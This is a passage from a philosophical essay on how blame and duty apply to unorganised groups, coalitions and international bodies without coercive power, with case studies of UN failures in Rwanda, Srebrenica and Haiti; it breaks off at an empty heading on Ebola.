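In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins (2023) now accepts part of the opposing case, arguing that a group that is not an agent can have abilities, so the neighbours can carry the piano. But she denies that large groups such as humanity can have obligations, because an obligation is supposed to guide action and humanity cannot consider its duty and decide to carry it out.

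Wringe could reply that the obligation guides people instead. In *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions*, he uses humanity's obligations to explain why individuals have duties to support certain kinds of institution. This leaves a quite narrow disagreement, because both sides can accept that people should help build such institutions. Wringe thinks they should because humanity has an obligation, while his opponents can say that the good the institutions would do is reason enough. The second explanation is simpler, and it works whether or not humanity can have duties.

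Another response is to separate blame from duty. Niels de Haan claims that a group that is not an agent can be responsible for an outcome without having breached a collective duty. He rejects the natural assumption that a group is to blame only for outcomes it had a duty to avoid, which implies that a group without duties is never to blame. His view would explain the feeling that bystanders failed together. But it seems unfair to blame anyone for doing something they had no duty to avoid, and it is unclear who would answer the charge on behalf of a group that cannot deliberate.

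The most useful reading gives the duty to each member. Collins allows that members of an unorganised group, and outsiders, can have duties to turn the group into an agent. No one can organise a group alone, so each person's duty is to take steps towards organising it, such as proposing a meeting, offering to cooperate if others will, or accepting someone else's offer. For example, a company could announce that it will stop a dangerous line of research if five named rivals also stop. The company can make this offer whatever its rivals do, even though stopping alone might achieve nothing.

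These duties to organise belong to individuals, not to the group, even though they connect one person's conduct with another's. Collins points out that a duty to give someone ten dollars also requires dealing with another person, or at least with their bank account, but belongs only to the person who owes the money.

On this reading, everyone might make sincere offers and still fail to agree, perhaps because each offer came with different conditions. A terrible harm could then follow even though nobody had neglected a duty. More often, people will have neglected small duties, and their combined blame will seem too small for the harm. List warns against assigning this kind of shortfall to the group.

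### Coalitions of the willing and the obligated

Some groups, such as coalitions of the willing, fall between a crowd and an organisation. These coalitions are temporary sets of states, sometimes with other bodies, that choose to act together on a particular crisis. Examples include the coalition that intervened in East Timor in 1999 and the one that invaded Iraq in 2003. Erskine argues that such coalitions are not moral agents, mainly because they have no established procedure that could commit members to a policy they do not favour. A coalition also cannot have had a duty to respond to a crisis if it didn't exist until states formed it in response. Collins, whose test is more permissive, disagrees about some coalitions.

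Erskine distinguishes members of a coalition from states acting separately. She draws on Larry May, who described social groups as "individuals in relationships". May argued that the members of a mob or an amateur sports team can do things together that can't be explained by looking at each member in isolation, even though the group is not a separate being. Erskine applies this to states that have compatible interests, are willing to cooperate and can deliberate informally.

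Erskine argues that cooperation increases each state's responsibility rather than dividing it among them, because each can now help to achieve something that was previously out of reach. If this applied only to states that had already joined a coalition, states would have a reason to stay out, so she extends it to those that could form one and haven't. On this view, states that failed to organise deserve some of the blame for a disaster that nobody prevented.

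In a 2022 commentary on Australia's responsibilities, Erskine extends the argument to existential threats. She lists nuclear war, climate change, COVID-19 and, "arguably", disruptive technologies such as artificial intelligence. Australia could not halt the pandemic or do much about climate change alone, but she argues that it still had demanding duties because it could create the necessary capacity by working with others. Where no intergovernmental organisation can respond effectively, she says, states like Australia should help form "coalitions of the obligated", a term she first used in writing about mass atrocities.

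The change of name matters because a state that would rather stay out may now be failing in a duty, not just unwilling. However, the argument holds only if the coalition has some prospect of success. If six countries are developing a dangerous technology and only five would ever join a coalition to restrain it, the coalition might do little more than leave the sixth ahead. The five might still have a duty to make the sixth an offer and to prepare for an accident, but not necessarily to stop developing the technology.

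Informal coalitions are also poorly suited to risks that last for decades. Erskine says that they lack formal organisations' ability to learn from past mistakes, and that states have a continuing duty to create or reform formal organisations. For a long-run risk, that second duty is probably the more important one. A coalition can respond to an emergency or start negotiations, but it may well have dissolved by the time the harm appears. Erskine also acknowledges the danger that states will use talk of duty as cover for bypassing the UN when it suits them.

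### Causing a harm without being to blame for it

Collins denies that unorganised groups can have duties or deserve blame, but she holds that they can be causally responsible. One way to defend this is to define a cause as whatever makes the difference to an outcome. Suppose twenty laboratories store a dangerous organism carelessly, and an outbreak is certain if at least twelve do so. If any one laboratory had been careful, the outbreak would still have happened. No single laboratory made the difference, but the group did, because there would have been no outbreak if they had all been careful.

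An industry can therefore literally cause a disaster, even if no firm in it does so alone. This suggests that regulators should change the common practice and not just punish one firm, but it does not show that the industry deserves blame. Each laboratory may deserve blame for its own carelessness, which is a less serious charge than causing the outbreak.

### Who must be named

"The world failed to act" may be a fair description of what happened. Anyone who means it as an accusation has to name at least one agent that existed at the time, such as a person, a government, a firm or an organisation, and say what that agent should have done with the powers it had. That could be calling a meeting, paying for research, or making or accepting a conditional offer, even if it would not have prevented the harm. If nobody can supply these details, the statement is about causes or expresses regret,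 and no one in particular has to answer it.

The rule allows one to accuse a small group like Held's bystanders, who could all see what to do, but the accusation should still identify them. Each passenger can tell that "The passengers in that carriage should have pulled him off" includes them. "Humanity should have prepared" is too vague, because a health minister who ignored a warning and a farmer who never heard it can both reasonably assume that it refers to someone else.

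The Independent Panel's complaint that "the world" ignored warnings about pandemics becomes an accusation once someone names a government that received a particular recommendation, had the means to follow it and chose not to. Similarly, anyone who says that the AI industry failed to agree on safety standards should say which firms refused to negotiate, which offered to adopt a standard if their rivals did, and which never replied. Although both belong to the same industry, a firm that made a serious offer and got no answer is much less to blame than one that ignored the offer.

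## What a body without coercive power could have done and foreseen

"Ought implies can" is the principle that nobody has a duty to do something they cannot do. It seems to leave a body without coercive power responsible for very little. Under this principle, a panel that cannot stop a government from running a dangerous laboratory has no duty to do so, and nobody can fairly blame it for failing.

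But the principle can also support giving such bodies duties. Collins points out that no single state could fulfil everyone's human rights. If anyone has a duty to fulfil them all, it must be an agent that could do so, such as an international organisation that can get states to act together. The same reasoning applies to a danger that no government can control alone.

### Settling an outcome and changing its probability

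How much the principle excuses depends on what "can" means. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, distinguishes a binary sense from a scalar one. In the binary sense, an outcome is feasible if some agent has an available action that gives it a greater than zero chance. That excuses almost nobody, because a brilliant speech might conceivably have changed every government's mind. In the scalar sense, feasibility is a matter of degree:

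SF(O) = P(O | max A)

The scalar feasibility of an outcome O is its probability if an agent takes the best available action, max A. This can be the best action available to any agent, or to the particular agent whose duties are in question.

The formula assumes that the agent tries. A panel that would never have dared to criticise its largest donor could still have done so, so its timidity is no excuse. Other agents' reluctance does affect what the panel could have done, because it makes success less likely.

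What an intergovernmental organisation could have done depends on whether its member states count as part of it. Suppose WHO's members could have paid for a vaccine stockpile but refused. If "WHO" includes its members, it could have built the stockpile and chose not to. If "WHO" means only the staff, the members' refusal was an obstacle, and the staff are answerable only for how hard they pressed the members to pay.

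In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (2012), Lawford-Smith derives a group's abilities from those of its members. Four removal men who drop a piano on a child can lift it together, so their firm can too, even if they are too squeamish to stay. The German military, by contrast, probably could not have overthrown Hitler, because any soldier who began planning a coup risked betrayal and death. *Distributing Collective Obligations* argues that inability rules out fewer collective duties than Lawford-Smith's account suggests, and that even the German army probably had such a duty. Governments that refuse to pay for a stockpile are much more like the removal men than the soldiers.

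International bodies can hardly ever guarantee an outcome. Doctors can't guarantee that their patients will live either, but they still have a duty to treat them. If responsibility required the power to guarantee outcomes, very few people would be responsible for anything that depends on other people's choices. The power to change the probability of an outcome must therefore be enough for a duty.

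If everyone who could have made a disaster slightly less likely were responsible for it, almost everyone would be. *How Omissions Aren't Special* (Greasley, 2023) observes that the things a person doesn't do are boundless. *Agency without Action* (Bonicalzi and De Caro, 2024) suggests looking only for people who could have intervened and were required to. A body's mandate largely determines what it is required to do. WHO would be wrong never to mention a new virus, but the international agency for telecommunications would not.

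A close legal parallel is the International Court of Justice's 2007 ruling on whether Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, which Bosnian Serb forces committed in July 1995. Serbia's authorities had claimed to be powerless. The Court held that a state has no duty to succeed in preventing genocide, but must use all means reasonably available to it. Even proof that those means would have failed is no defence, partly because several states doing their duty together might achieve what one could not. The Court found that Serbia had done nothing, despite its close political, military and financial links with the perpetrators.

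Serbia was far more powerful than an advisory panel, and the Court confined its reasoning to the Genocide Convention. But the Court's standard requires less of a state that has less capacity to influence the people concerned. An American general testified that Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, claimed to have warned the Bosnian Serb commander, who didn't listen. Milošević denied saying this. The Court treated the remark as a sign that he knew of the danger, not as a defence. A warning might well be a defence for a panel that can do nothing else.

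### A warning that cuts the risk from 10% to 7%

Suppose a timely warning from a panel would have cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 7%, but the panel stayed silent and the disaster happened. In 100 similar cases, there would be on average ten disasters without a warning and seven with one. Assuming that warnings never cause disasters, a warning would have prevented three of those ten, so there is a 30% chance that it would have prevented this one.

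The panel is responsible for not removing three percentage points of risk when it could have. This is a serious failure, because if the disaster would kill a million people, three points amount to 30,000 expected deaths. But the panel is not responsible for the disaster as if it had caused it, because the disaster would probably have happened anyway. Nor is it responsible for the remaining 7%, which it had no power to remove. It would not have been at fault if it had given the warning and the disaster had still happened.

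English law is usually stricter about causation. A claimant whose case is more than 50% likely to be true wins full damages, and anyone else gets nothing (Fordham, 2005, *Loss of Chance*). In the House of Lords case *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a doctor had mistaken a cancerous lump for a harmless one, which delayed treatment by nine months. According to the law firm CMS, the delay cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Black reports in *Ghost of a chance* that the judges decided by three to two that the lost chance was not enough for damages. One dissenting judge thought that patients whose chances had been below 50% deserved a remedy as much as those with better chances.

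Whatever its merits in medicine, the majority's rule would excuse weak bodies far too often. Suppose warnings from three panels would each have cut the remaining risk by 30%, together lowering it from 10% to about 3.4%. If all three panels stay silent and the disaster happens, the three warnings together would probably have prevented it, but each panel could correctly say that its own warning probably would not have.

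The International Court of Justice avoided this result by separating fault from compensation. It declared that Serbia had breached its duty, but awarded Bosnia no money for it, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the genocide. A similar division makes sense for panels. Critics can blame a panel for its silence without proving that a warning would have worked, but they need more than its silence to hold it liable for all the damage. A fund that paid 30% of the damage would be a reasonable compromise.

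The Court also held that a state breaches this duty only if genocide occurs. That would be a strange moral rule, because in the example a silent panel would escape criticism nine times out of ten by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* discusses Bernard Williams's case of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art. Williams thinks only success can justify that choice. The panel's silence is different, because a lucky escape does not make it a better decision. People can criticise the silence whether or not the disaster happens, although the panel will have victims to answer to only if it does.

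Adams (2014) argues in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that people can be responsible for a bad outcome without being at fault, because it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. A panel with a small staff might sensibly study the more likely of two dangers, and then the other might happen. The panel would not deserve blame, but it might still owe the victims an explanation.

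### Neglecting the powers it has

A body with the power to investigate can fail by not investigating, or by not reporting what it finds. Withholding findings is sometimes justified, for example if publishing the details would help someone make a weapon, but the body can then inform governments privately. It is not justified merely to spare a donor embarrassment.

A panel that warns late has partly failed. If a warning two years ahead would cut the risk from 10% to 7%, the same warning two weeks ahead might cut it only to 9.5%. The delay would then lose 2.5 of the 3 percentage points of risk reduction that the panel could have achieved. Panels that work by consensus are especially prone to this, because they can't issue a warning until the last member agrees.

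Standards are weak if every firm already meets them. Such standards can even make things worse, because a firm that would have done more may stop at the official minimum. One test of a standard is whether anyone had to change what they were doing to meet it.

Approving something too easily is worse than failing to warn, because false reassurance can increase the danger. The body can't use its lack of coercive power as an excuse, since it needs none to withhold a certificate. The same is true of lending legitimacy to a summit or agreement that the body privately thinks is useless.

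A body that can convene governments fails if it never calls a meeting or invites only governments that already agree. If some governments refuse to come, the body has at least established which ones.

Finally, a body can fail to ask for more power. Lawford-Smith notes that what agents can do later depends on what they do now. Someone who can't speak Portuguese can enrol in a class, and an existing group can always try to extend its powers. A panel with no right to inspect laboratories can't inspect them this year, but it can ask for the right. If governments refuse, they will have to answer for the missing inspections.

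### A weak mandate as an excuse

*How to Punish Collective Agents* (2011), a reply to Erskine, describes her distinction between weak institutions, whose internal problems limit what they can do, and constrained ones, which face external limits such as a lack of money. She calls an institution delinquent only if it fails in a duty and is neither weak nor constrained.

This seems fair when the limits are not the institution's own doing. But a drunk driver who can't brake in time is still to blame for getting drunk. *On Moral Obligations and Our Chances of Fulfilling Them* uses the term "chance-affecting action" for anything an agent does that makes it more or less likely to do its duty later. Adopting a rule that lets any one member block a warning is one such action, so a panel that wrote this rule for itself can't use it as a complete excuse.

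If the founding mandate is too weak, the governments that wrote it are to blame. But the people they invite to serve can refuse, and one might think they should if the body will be too weak to do its job.

Candidates should usually accept a weak panel. Suppose a weak panel would cut the danger by 30% and a strong one by 50%, and that if the candidates refuse, governments will create either the strong panel or none. Refusing is then better only if it has more than a 60% chance of producing the strong panel, and candidates will rarely have that much bargaining power.

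A body that accepts a mandate without coercive power takes on other duties. A lifeguard might rightly take a job at a beach with no rescue boat if the alternative is no lifeguard at all, but she should tell swimmers there is no boat and keep asking for one. Lack of power is a much weaker excuse for a panel that advertises itself as the world's protection against some danger and never mentions that governments can ignore it. The excuse also weakens with time, since a body that has accepted the same limits for twenty years without complaint has had many chances to challenge them.

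### Whether a body can warn too often

Luciano Floridi (2026), in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that international bodies have issued too many unenforced declarations about AI. He compares this to printing money. If a central bank issues more currency but there are no more goods to buy, each note buys less. Likewise, if declarations multiply without more enforcement, each one influences people less.

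Floridi thinks people stop responding to warnings because they have learned that nobody will act, even though the danger has been real every time. In Aesop's fable, by contrast, the villagers ignore the boy because his first alarms were false. Audiences tire of hearing that each summit is historic, and distrust spreads to other institutions. Firms sign because signing places no burden on them, and then change very little.

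He adds that empty declarations can be worse than none, because the public assumes someone is in charge and campaigners spend their time drafting principles. Governments can answer demands for binding rules by saying that work is already under way.

Floridi objects to non-binding rules only when they take the place of binding law, and calls such rules "substitutive". He calls them "iterative" if they lead towards binding law, as decades of voluntary data protection guidelines did in Europe. He suggests checking a draft for four things: a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding agreement, tasks for identifiable parties, and some monitoring. A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, and experts who find none after several drafts have grounds to suspect that they are wasting their time.

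Floridi's evidence that repetition has reduced the influence of AI declarations is fairly thin. He cites Breznitz's 1984 research, which found that people respond less to repeated warnings when nothing follows, but he does not measure whether earlier AI declarations made governments take later ones less seriously. His comparison with nuclear weapons also suggests patience. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968, so a critic in 1955 could have dismissed ten years of nuclear diplomacy as empty talk. Floridi replies that AI changes faster and that powerful actors benefit from keeping its governance fragmented. The speed of change is a good reason to hurry, but it does not show that declarations do harm.

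His argument also applies better to declarations, which state what people ought to do, than to warnings, which can give people new information. A third report on the same danger is worth having if it contains new evidence.

Still, a body can do wrong by warning too often. Suppose that governments trust the panel less after several careless alarms, so its next warning cuts the risk from 10% to 8.5% instead of 7%. The careless alarms have halved the warning's effect, and the panel is to blame if it should have foreseen this.

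However, a false alarm is not always careless. When a panel correctly reports a 10% risk, no disaster follows nine times out of ten. The panel can protect its reputation by stating the probability, so that nobody mistakes the warning for a prediction that disaster will happen.

Floridi says that the institutions share responsibility for the problem and have a duty to coordinate restraint, since one body's silence would make little difference. As with other unorganised groups, the duty is better assigned to each member. For example, each institution could propose that one of them publish the main assessment each year and that the others endorse it or explain why they disagree. No such arrangement should stop a body from reporting new evidence of a serious danger.

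### What a careful body should have foreseen

A real panel often lacks precise figures like 10% and 7% because it faces deep uncertainty, which means that experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on what might happen. That makes it hard to say what the panel should have known.

The International Court of Justice held that Serbia's duty to act began when it knew, or should normally have known, of a serious danger of genocide, even if it was not certain that genocide would follow. This is a sensible standard for panels too. It demands more of a body whose job is to watch for a particular danger, because such a body should normally know more than others.

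Sometimes a body doesn't know about a problem because it has arranged things badly. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* discusses people who forget a dog in a hot car and seem blameworthy although they were unaware of it. "Tracing" views explain this blame by an earlier fault. If a panel never heard about accidents because it gave laboratory staff no safe way to report them, its fault was failing to provide one. Its ignorance is a much better excuse if it provided a good reporting channel that nobody used.

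Precaution means acting against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. In a modest form, it means only that uncertainty is no reason to put off affordable measures. A stronger form forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe. This is unworkable because forbidding a technology might also cause a catastrophe, for instance by blocking a vaccine.

A body that can only advise has less reason to fear being wrong, because governments can ignore a mistaken warning more easily than they can undo a mistaken ban. It should therefore issue warnings on weaker evidence than a regulator would need to ban something. Waiting for proof is risky because, as the UN's scientific panel on AI has said, clear evidence may come too late.

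Foresight is difficult to judge afterwards because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows it happened. After a disaster, investigators will find the memo that predicted it. If the panel received forty equally credible memos that year, each about a different danger, the investigators should read all forty and ask whether a sensible panel would have picked out the right one. They could also give the file, with the names changed, to experts who don't know the outcome.

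The opposite mistake is to accept that "nobody could have known" when somebody knew and said so. A panel can guard against both mistakes by recording its estimates and reasons at the time, including why it set a danger aside.

### How small risks add up

Some dangers that look negligible in any one year add up over decades. If a disaster has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%. Halving the yearly risk to 0.1% lowers that to about 4.9%. The calculation assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that the years are independent.

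A director who halves the risk over a five-year term reduces it only from about 1% to 0.5%, which is easy to neglect when there are more urgent things to do. Ten directors in a row could neglect it for the same reason, and the organisation would then have missed a reduction of nearly five percentage points over fifty years.

Delay also adds risk, even when no disaster happens in the meantime. If the organisation waits ten years before halving the risk, the total risk over 50 years is about 5.8% instead of 4.9%. The organisation's plans and budgets would show that the delay had been a mistake, which nobody could ever tell from events alone.

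### Staff turnover and successors

Adding up the failures of ten directors makes sense only if they ran the same organisation. An intergovernmental organisation survives changes of staff, but Collins adds that a large enough change in the broad structure of its secretariat, staff relations and headquarters would produce a different one. The International Court of Justice treated Serbia as the same state before and after its change of regime in 2000, holding it responsible for failing to cooperate with a war crimes tribunal in both periods.

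Under Collins's condition, an organisation that failed badly might reform itself so thoroughly that it became a new one, and then deny having done anything wrong. It would be unfortunate if sincere reform helped an organisation escape blame in this way, when one that made only superficial changes would still be to blame.

Duties and liability can pass to a successor even if blame doesn't. If governments replace the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board with a permanent monitor, the new body will not deserve blame for the Board's mistakes. But if it takes over the Board's task and records, it should follow up the warnings the Board left unfinished, and if it takes over the Board's money, it should pay the Board's debts. Similarly, a new director is not guilty of what a predecessor did, but is guilty of ignoring the problem after finding it.

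### People not yet born

Many of the people a long-run risk threatens do not exist yet. It may seem obvious that a body can wrong them by failing to act, just as someone who buries broken glass in the woods can wrong a child who steps on it a century later.

The non-identity problem, made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit, complicates the claim that a policy decision can wrong people not yet born. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, and a major policy changes whom people meet and when they have children. Suppose governments ignore a panel's advice to restrict a technology, and 60 years later an accident with it kills a 30-year-old woman. If they had followed the advice, she might never have been born. If her life was worth living, the decision did not make her worse off, so it is unclear how the decision wronged her.

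One reply is that a decision can be wrong without making any particular person worse off. An outcome in which an accident kills people at 30 is worse than one in which different people live to 80. Another reply is that people have a claim not to die in a preventable accident, even if they owe their existence to the policy that led to it. The first reply seems stronger, because it doesn't require comparing the woman's life with never having existed. But it does require a way to compare populations of different sizes, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

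For a permanent body, the problem matters less than it seems, because the body's duty continues after its first decision. It can warn again when the woman is 10 and when she is 29. She exists by then, so a warning that prevents the accident would make her better off. The problem is more serious for a panel that gives advice once and closes before she is born.

If the accident kills everyone, the body wrongs at least the people alive at the time. It may also do wrong by preventing later generations from existing, but it doesn't need to settle that question to have a very strong reason to act.

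Blame after the event cannot be the main tool against a harm that may leave no survivors. Even the threat of blame is a poor deterrent, since officials know they will face it only if someone survives. The International Court's rule that a duty to prevent an event is breached only if the event occurs would be useless here, because no one could be held responsible until after the disaster. Someone has to judge the body before anything goes wrong, by checking every few years whether it investigated the danger, published what it found and asked for the powers it lacked.

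## Four past failures of international bodies

Official inquiries have examined several disasters that an international body helped to cause or failed to prevent. Four are documented well enough to show who knew what and when: the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, the cholera epidemic in Haiti from 2010 and the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

### Rwanda, 1994

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of about 800,000 people in Rwanda, most of them Tutsi. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country when the killing began. Two weeks later, on 21 April, the Security Council voted to cut the force to about 270.

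The United Nations' independent inquiry (1999), led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, found that warnings had reached the organisation long before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. In August 1993 a UN human rights investigator had published a report on whether massacres of Tutsi already amounted to genocide. The team that planned the peacekeeping force that month had apparently never heard of it. Its leader, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered how many troops to ask for if he had known. The planners' ignorance of the report is a poor excuse for the UN, because passing reports between its own offices is one of the few things an organisation fully controls.

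On 11 January 1994 Dallaire, by then the force's commander, cabled New York about an informant who trained militiamen. The informant had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes, and that the militia planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. He offered to reveal a store of at least 135 weapons, and Dallaire planned to raid it within 36 hours. Officials at headquarters forbade the raid because they thought it exceeded the force's mandate, and told Dallaire to raise the matter with Rwanda's president. The president promised to investigate but never reported back.

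The United Nations inquiry criticised the officials for not briefing the Secretary-General or telling the Council after they ruled out the raid, even in February, when it was clear that the president had done nothing. It did not criticise the decision to rule out the raid. The Council had deliberately left the recovery of arms out of the mandate, and the offer might have been a trap. But if the mandate was too weak, the officials should have asked the Council to strengthen it. Officials in a body with no soldiers could also fail to inform their superiors or ask for a stronger mandate.

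It is less clear that the Council would have listened. Dallaire's team had estimated that the job required 4,500 troops, while the United States suggested sending a symbolic 100. UN officials expected the Council to refuse the larger number, so the Secretary-General asked for 2,548. This kind of caution makes blame harder to assign, because governments never have to reject the requests that officials expect them to refuse.

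By 21 April no member of the Council could claim not to know what was happening. Rwandan soldiers had killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium had withdrawn its troops, as the militia had hoped, and was lobbying for the whole force to leave. The vote to cut the force was unanimous, but Nigeria stated that the non-aligned members preferred a stronger force and had given up because there was no political will for one. The decision resulted from bargaining in the Council and did not simply reflect what each member already wanted, so it is fair to blame the Council as well as the states that pushed for the cut.

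It is uncertain how much harm the cut itself did. The inquiry thought that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres, but this force was short of ammunition, food and water, and some of its contingents no longer obeyed Dallaire. Dallaire himself had asked to keep at least 250 troops, to avoid a complete withdrawal. Even the reduced force moved 3,904 displaced people during the fighting in Kigali between 27 May and 20 June.

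On 17 May the Council changed its mind and authorised an expansion to 5,500 troops. By 25 July, after the genocide had ended, the force still had only 550. Most of the blame for this delay falls on the many governments that sent no troops. The inquiry assigned responsibility to the Secretary-General, his staff, the Council, the peacekeeping force and the wider membership, and called on the organisation and the states concerned to apologise.

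The political scientist Michael Barnett puts more weight on the organisation itself, arguing, as Collins reports, that the UN's "cultural landscape" played a crucial part. The cables offer some support for this, because headquarters kept insisting on neutrality and on avoiding force, especially after the deaths of peacekeepers in Somalia in 1993. The culture may explain why so many officials made the same mistake, but they still had a choice, since Dallaire worked in the same organisation and kept asking for permission to act.

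### Srebrenica, 1995

In April 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica, a besieged Muslim enclave in eastern Bosnia, a "safe area", and it soon added five others. The UN's commander estimated that deterring attacks on these areas would take about 34,000 more troops. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019), the Secretary-General also described a "light option" of around 7,600, which matched what governments seemed likely to send, and the Council chose that. When Bosnian Serb forces attacked in July 1995, about 150 lightly armed Dutch soldiers faced 2,000 of them. The town fell on 11 July, and according to DW, the Serb forces then murdered 8,000 men and boys.

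Kofi Annan, who ran UN peacekeeping when Srebrenica fell in 1995, was Secretary-General when he presented the UN's official assessment, *The Fall of Srebrenica* (1999). He included himself among the officials who had been deeply reluctant to use NATO air power, their only means of responding to a serious attack. They feared reprisals against peacekeepers and didn't want to seem to be joining the war. These fears had some basis, since the Serbs had taken peacekeepers hostage that May. But Annan concluded that the officials had been wrong to keep saying publicly that air power was a last resort, because the attackers also heard these statements.

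Annan also described failures of reporting, which had nothing to do with force. According to the United Nations' own report, the day before Srebrenica fell, officials told the Council that the Serbs were not attacking when they were, and left out urgent requests for air power. Annan doubted that accurate reports would have changed much, because many Council members had their own sources. But in the days after the fall, Dutch soldiers did not fully report the sinister signs they had seen, and he thought that prompt, detailed reports might have saved some lives.

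Annan also blamed "the international community as a whole", which singles out no one, but the rest of his assessment is more specific. He criticised officials for holding back air power and the Council for creating safe areas without the means to defend them, and he placed the primary responsibility on the people who planned and carried out the killings.

Anthony Lang, another international relations scholar whom Collins discusses, blames the Security Council as a body. He argues that its structure did more than any single member to produce the safe-area resolutions, and that the UN's culture led commanders into mistakes. The choice of the light option fits the first claim well. A council that needs its members' agreement and depends on states to volunteer troops will be tempted to promise more protection than it can provide. Still, the Council's structure did not force it to call the town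 safe. Like the lifeguard without a boat, it could have told people how little protection they had.

### How the Dutch court reached 10%

The victims' relatives could not sue the UN because the Dutch Supreme Court had upheld its immunity in 2012. Their case against the Netherlands reached the same court in 2019.

The judges first considered whether the soldiers' acts should be attributed to the UN or the Dutch state. Until 11 p.m. on 11 July, the UN had command of the battalion and the Dutch state did not have effective control of it, so the state was not liable for the loss of the town. After that, the state had effective control, so the soldiers' conduct during the evacuation counted as the state's own.

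The court then asked what the battalion's commanders knew. By the evening of 12 July they had good reason to think that the Serbs would abuse or kill the male refugees. A lieutenant had seen the men's identity papers piled in a garden, and people in the Dutch compound heard single shots during the night, at intervals that suggested executions. By the next morning soldiers had found nine bodies.

On 13 July the battalion nevertheless kept helping with the evacuation, during which the Serbs separated the men from their families. The court held that this help was not wrongful in the case of refugees outside the compound, because the Serbs would have taken the men anyway and the soldiers, by keeping order, protected women, children and elderly people from being trampled. But nothing indicated that the Serbs knew about the roughly 350 men inside the compound. The soldiers could have warned these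 men and let them choose to stay, and the court held that it was wrongful not to.

Finally, the judges estimated the chance that the men would have escaped the Serbs if they had stayed in the compound. A lower court had put it at 30%, mainly because the Serbs had so far left the UN troops there alone. The Supreme Court thought this was weak evidence, since the Serbs had not yet had a reason to attack. They would soon have found the men, and they could have cut off supplies or threatened an assault. Air support had hardly ever arrived. But the Serbs might not have dared to attack UN troops openly, and foreign governments might have put pressure on them in time. The court set the chance at 10%, which it called small but not negligible. The state therefore owed the relatives of these men 10% of their damages.

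The judges had no formula for this number, and others might have said 5% or 20%. A rough estimate is still fairer than the two simplest alternatives, which are to give the relatives nothing because the men would probably have died anyway, or to make the state pay in full for deaths it probably could not have prevented. The first is close to what the English judges decided in *Gregg v. Scott*.

The 10% in the ruling is the chance of survival that the soldiers took away from these men, not the Netherlands' share of the blame for the massacre, and it does not reduce the killers' responsibility. A 10% chance for each of 350 men amounts to 35 expected survivors, less than half of 1% of the 8,000 dead. The relatives did not regard the ruling as settling the question of blame. According to DW, Munira Subasic, who helped to bring the case, told reporters that the Dutch "will always have a stain".

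### Haiti, from 2010

In October 2010, nine months after a devastating earthquake, Haiti had its first recorded outbreak of cholera. *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2016), a report by the UN's own human rights investigator on extreme poverty, traced the outbreak to a UN camp. Peacekeepers had just arrived from Nepal after training in Kathmandu during a cholera outbreak. On 16 or 17 October, a contractor emptied the camp's waste tanks. The disposal pit was full, so the driver dumped the sewage, and much of it flowed into a stream and on to the Artibonite River.

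Villagers downstream soon fell ill, and cholera spread to all ten of Haiti's administrative departments within a month of the first reported case. The United Nations' *A new approach to cholera in Haiti* (2016) gives 794,630 suspected cases and 9,307 deaths up to 18 October 2016. The true death toll is probably much higher, according to studies that Alston cites.

The UN could have dug a bigger pit or checked what its contractor was doing without persuading any government to cooperate, so its lack of coercive power does not excuse it. It could also have foreseen the danger, because the outbreak in Kathmandu was public knowledge and many Haitians had neither clean water nor decent toilets.

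The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, appointed four experts to find the source. In May 2011 they reported that human activity had contaminated the river with a South Asian strain of the bacteria. They said the epidemic also depended on Haiti's poor sanitation and health care, and was nobody's fault. In 2013 they wrote that people associated with the camp were the most likely source, but that they had found no fault because nobody had introduced the disease deliberately.

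This confuses fault with intention. A driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at his phone is at fault even though he didn't mean to hit anyone. Haiti's poor sanitation doesn't excuse the UN either, because the UN was working in the country and knew how vulnerable people were. The contractor and the Nepalese contingent may share the blame with the UN, which was running the mission.

For years the UN rejected all claims for compensation and refused to set up a procedure for hearing them. Alston called this "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". He also noted that officials avoided the subject by writing that cholera had "emerged" or "occurred", urging people to look to the future, and dismissing questions about responsibility as a "blame game".

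In August 2016 an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity. The Deputy Secretary-General, Jan Eliasson, said the ruling had made an apology possible, according to Global Issues' *UN "Profoundly Sorry" for Haiti Cholera Outbreak* (2016). On 1 December Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised on the UN's behalf, saying it "simply did not do enough" and was "profoundly sorry" for its role in the outbreak. Two weeks later the General Assembly recognised that the UN had a moral responsibility to the victims.

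In this case, "moral responsibility" meant that the UN accepted some blame for what had happened, through its apology, and a duty to help, through its plans for assistance. It did not include liability, because the UN never conceded that any victim had a right to payment. The apology came, uncomfortably, only once the organisation was safe from a lawsuit. Eliasson defended immunity because it protects peacekeeping and humanitarian work, which is a serious consideration. But Alston argued that the UN could have accepted the claims and offered a remedy without giving up its immunity in court.

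Ban planned to raise about $400 million over two years, half to fight cholera and improve water and sanitation, and half to help the people cholera had hurt most. Contributions were voluntary. In 2020 a group of UN human rights experts complained that the UN had raised only about 5% of the money. The full amount would have been about $500 per suspected case, but the amount raised was about $25. Governments that recognised the moral responsibility and then paid nothing share the blame for this second failure with the UN, which had raised victims' hopes with a sum it had no power to collect.

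### Ebola, 2014

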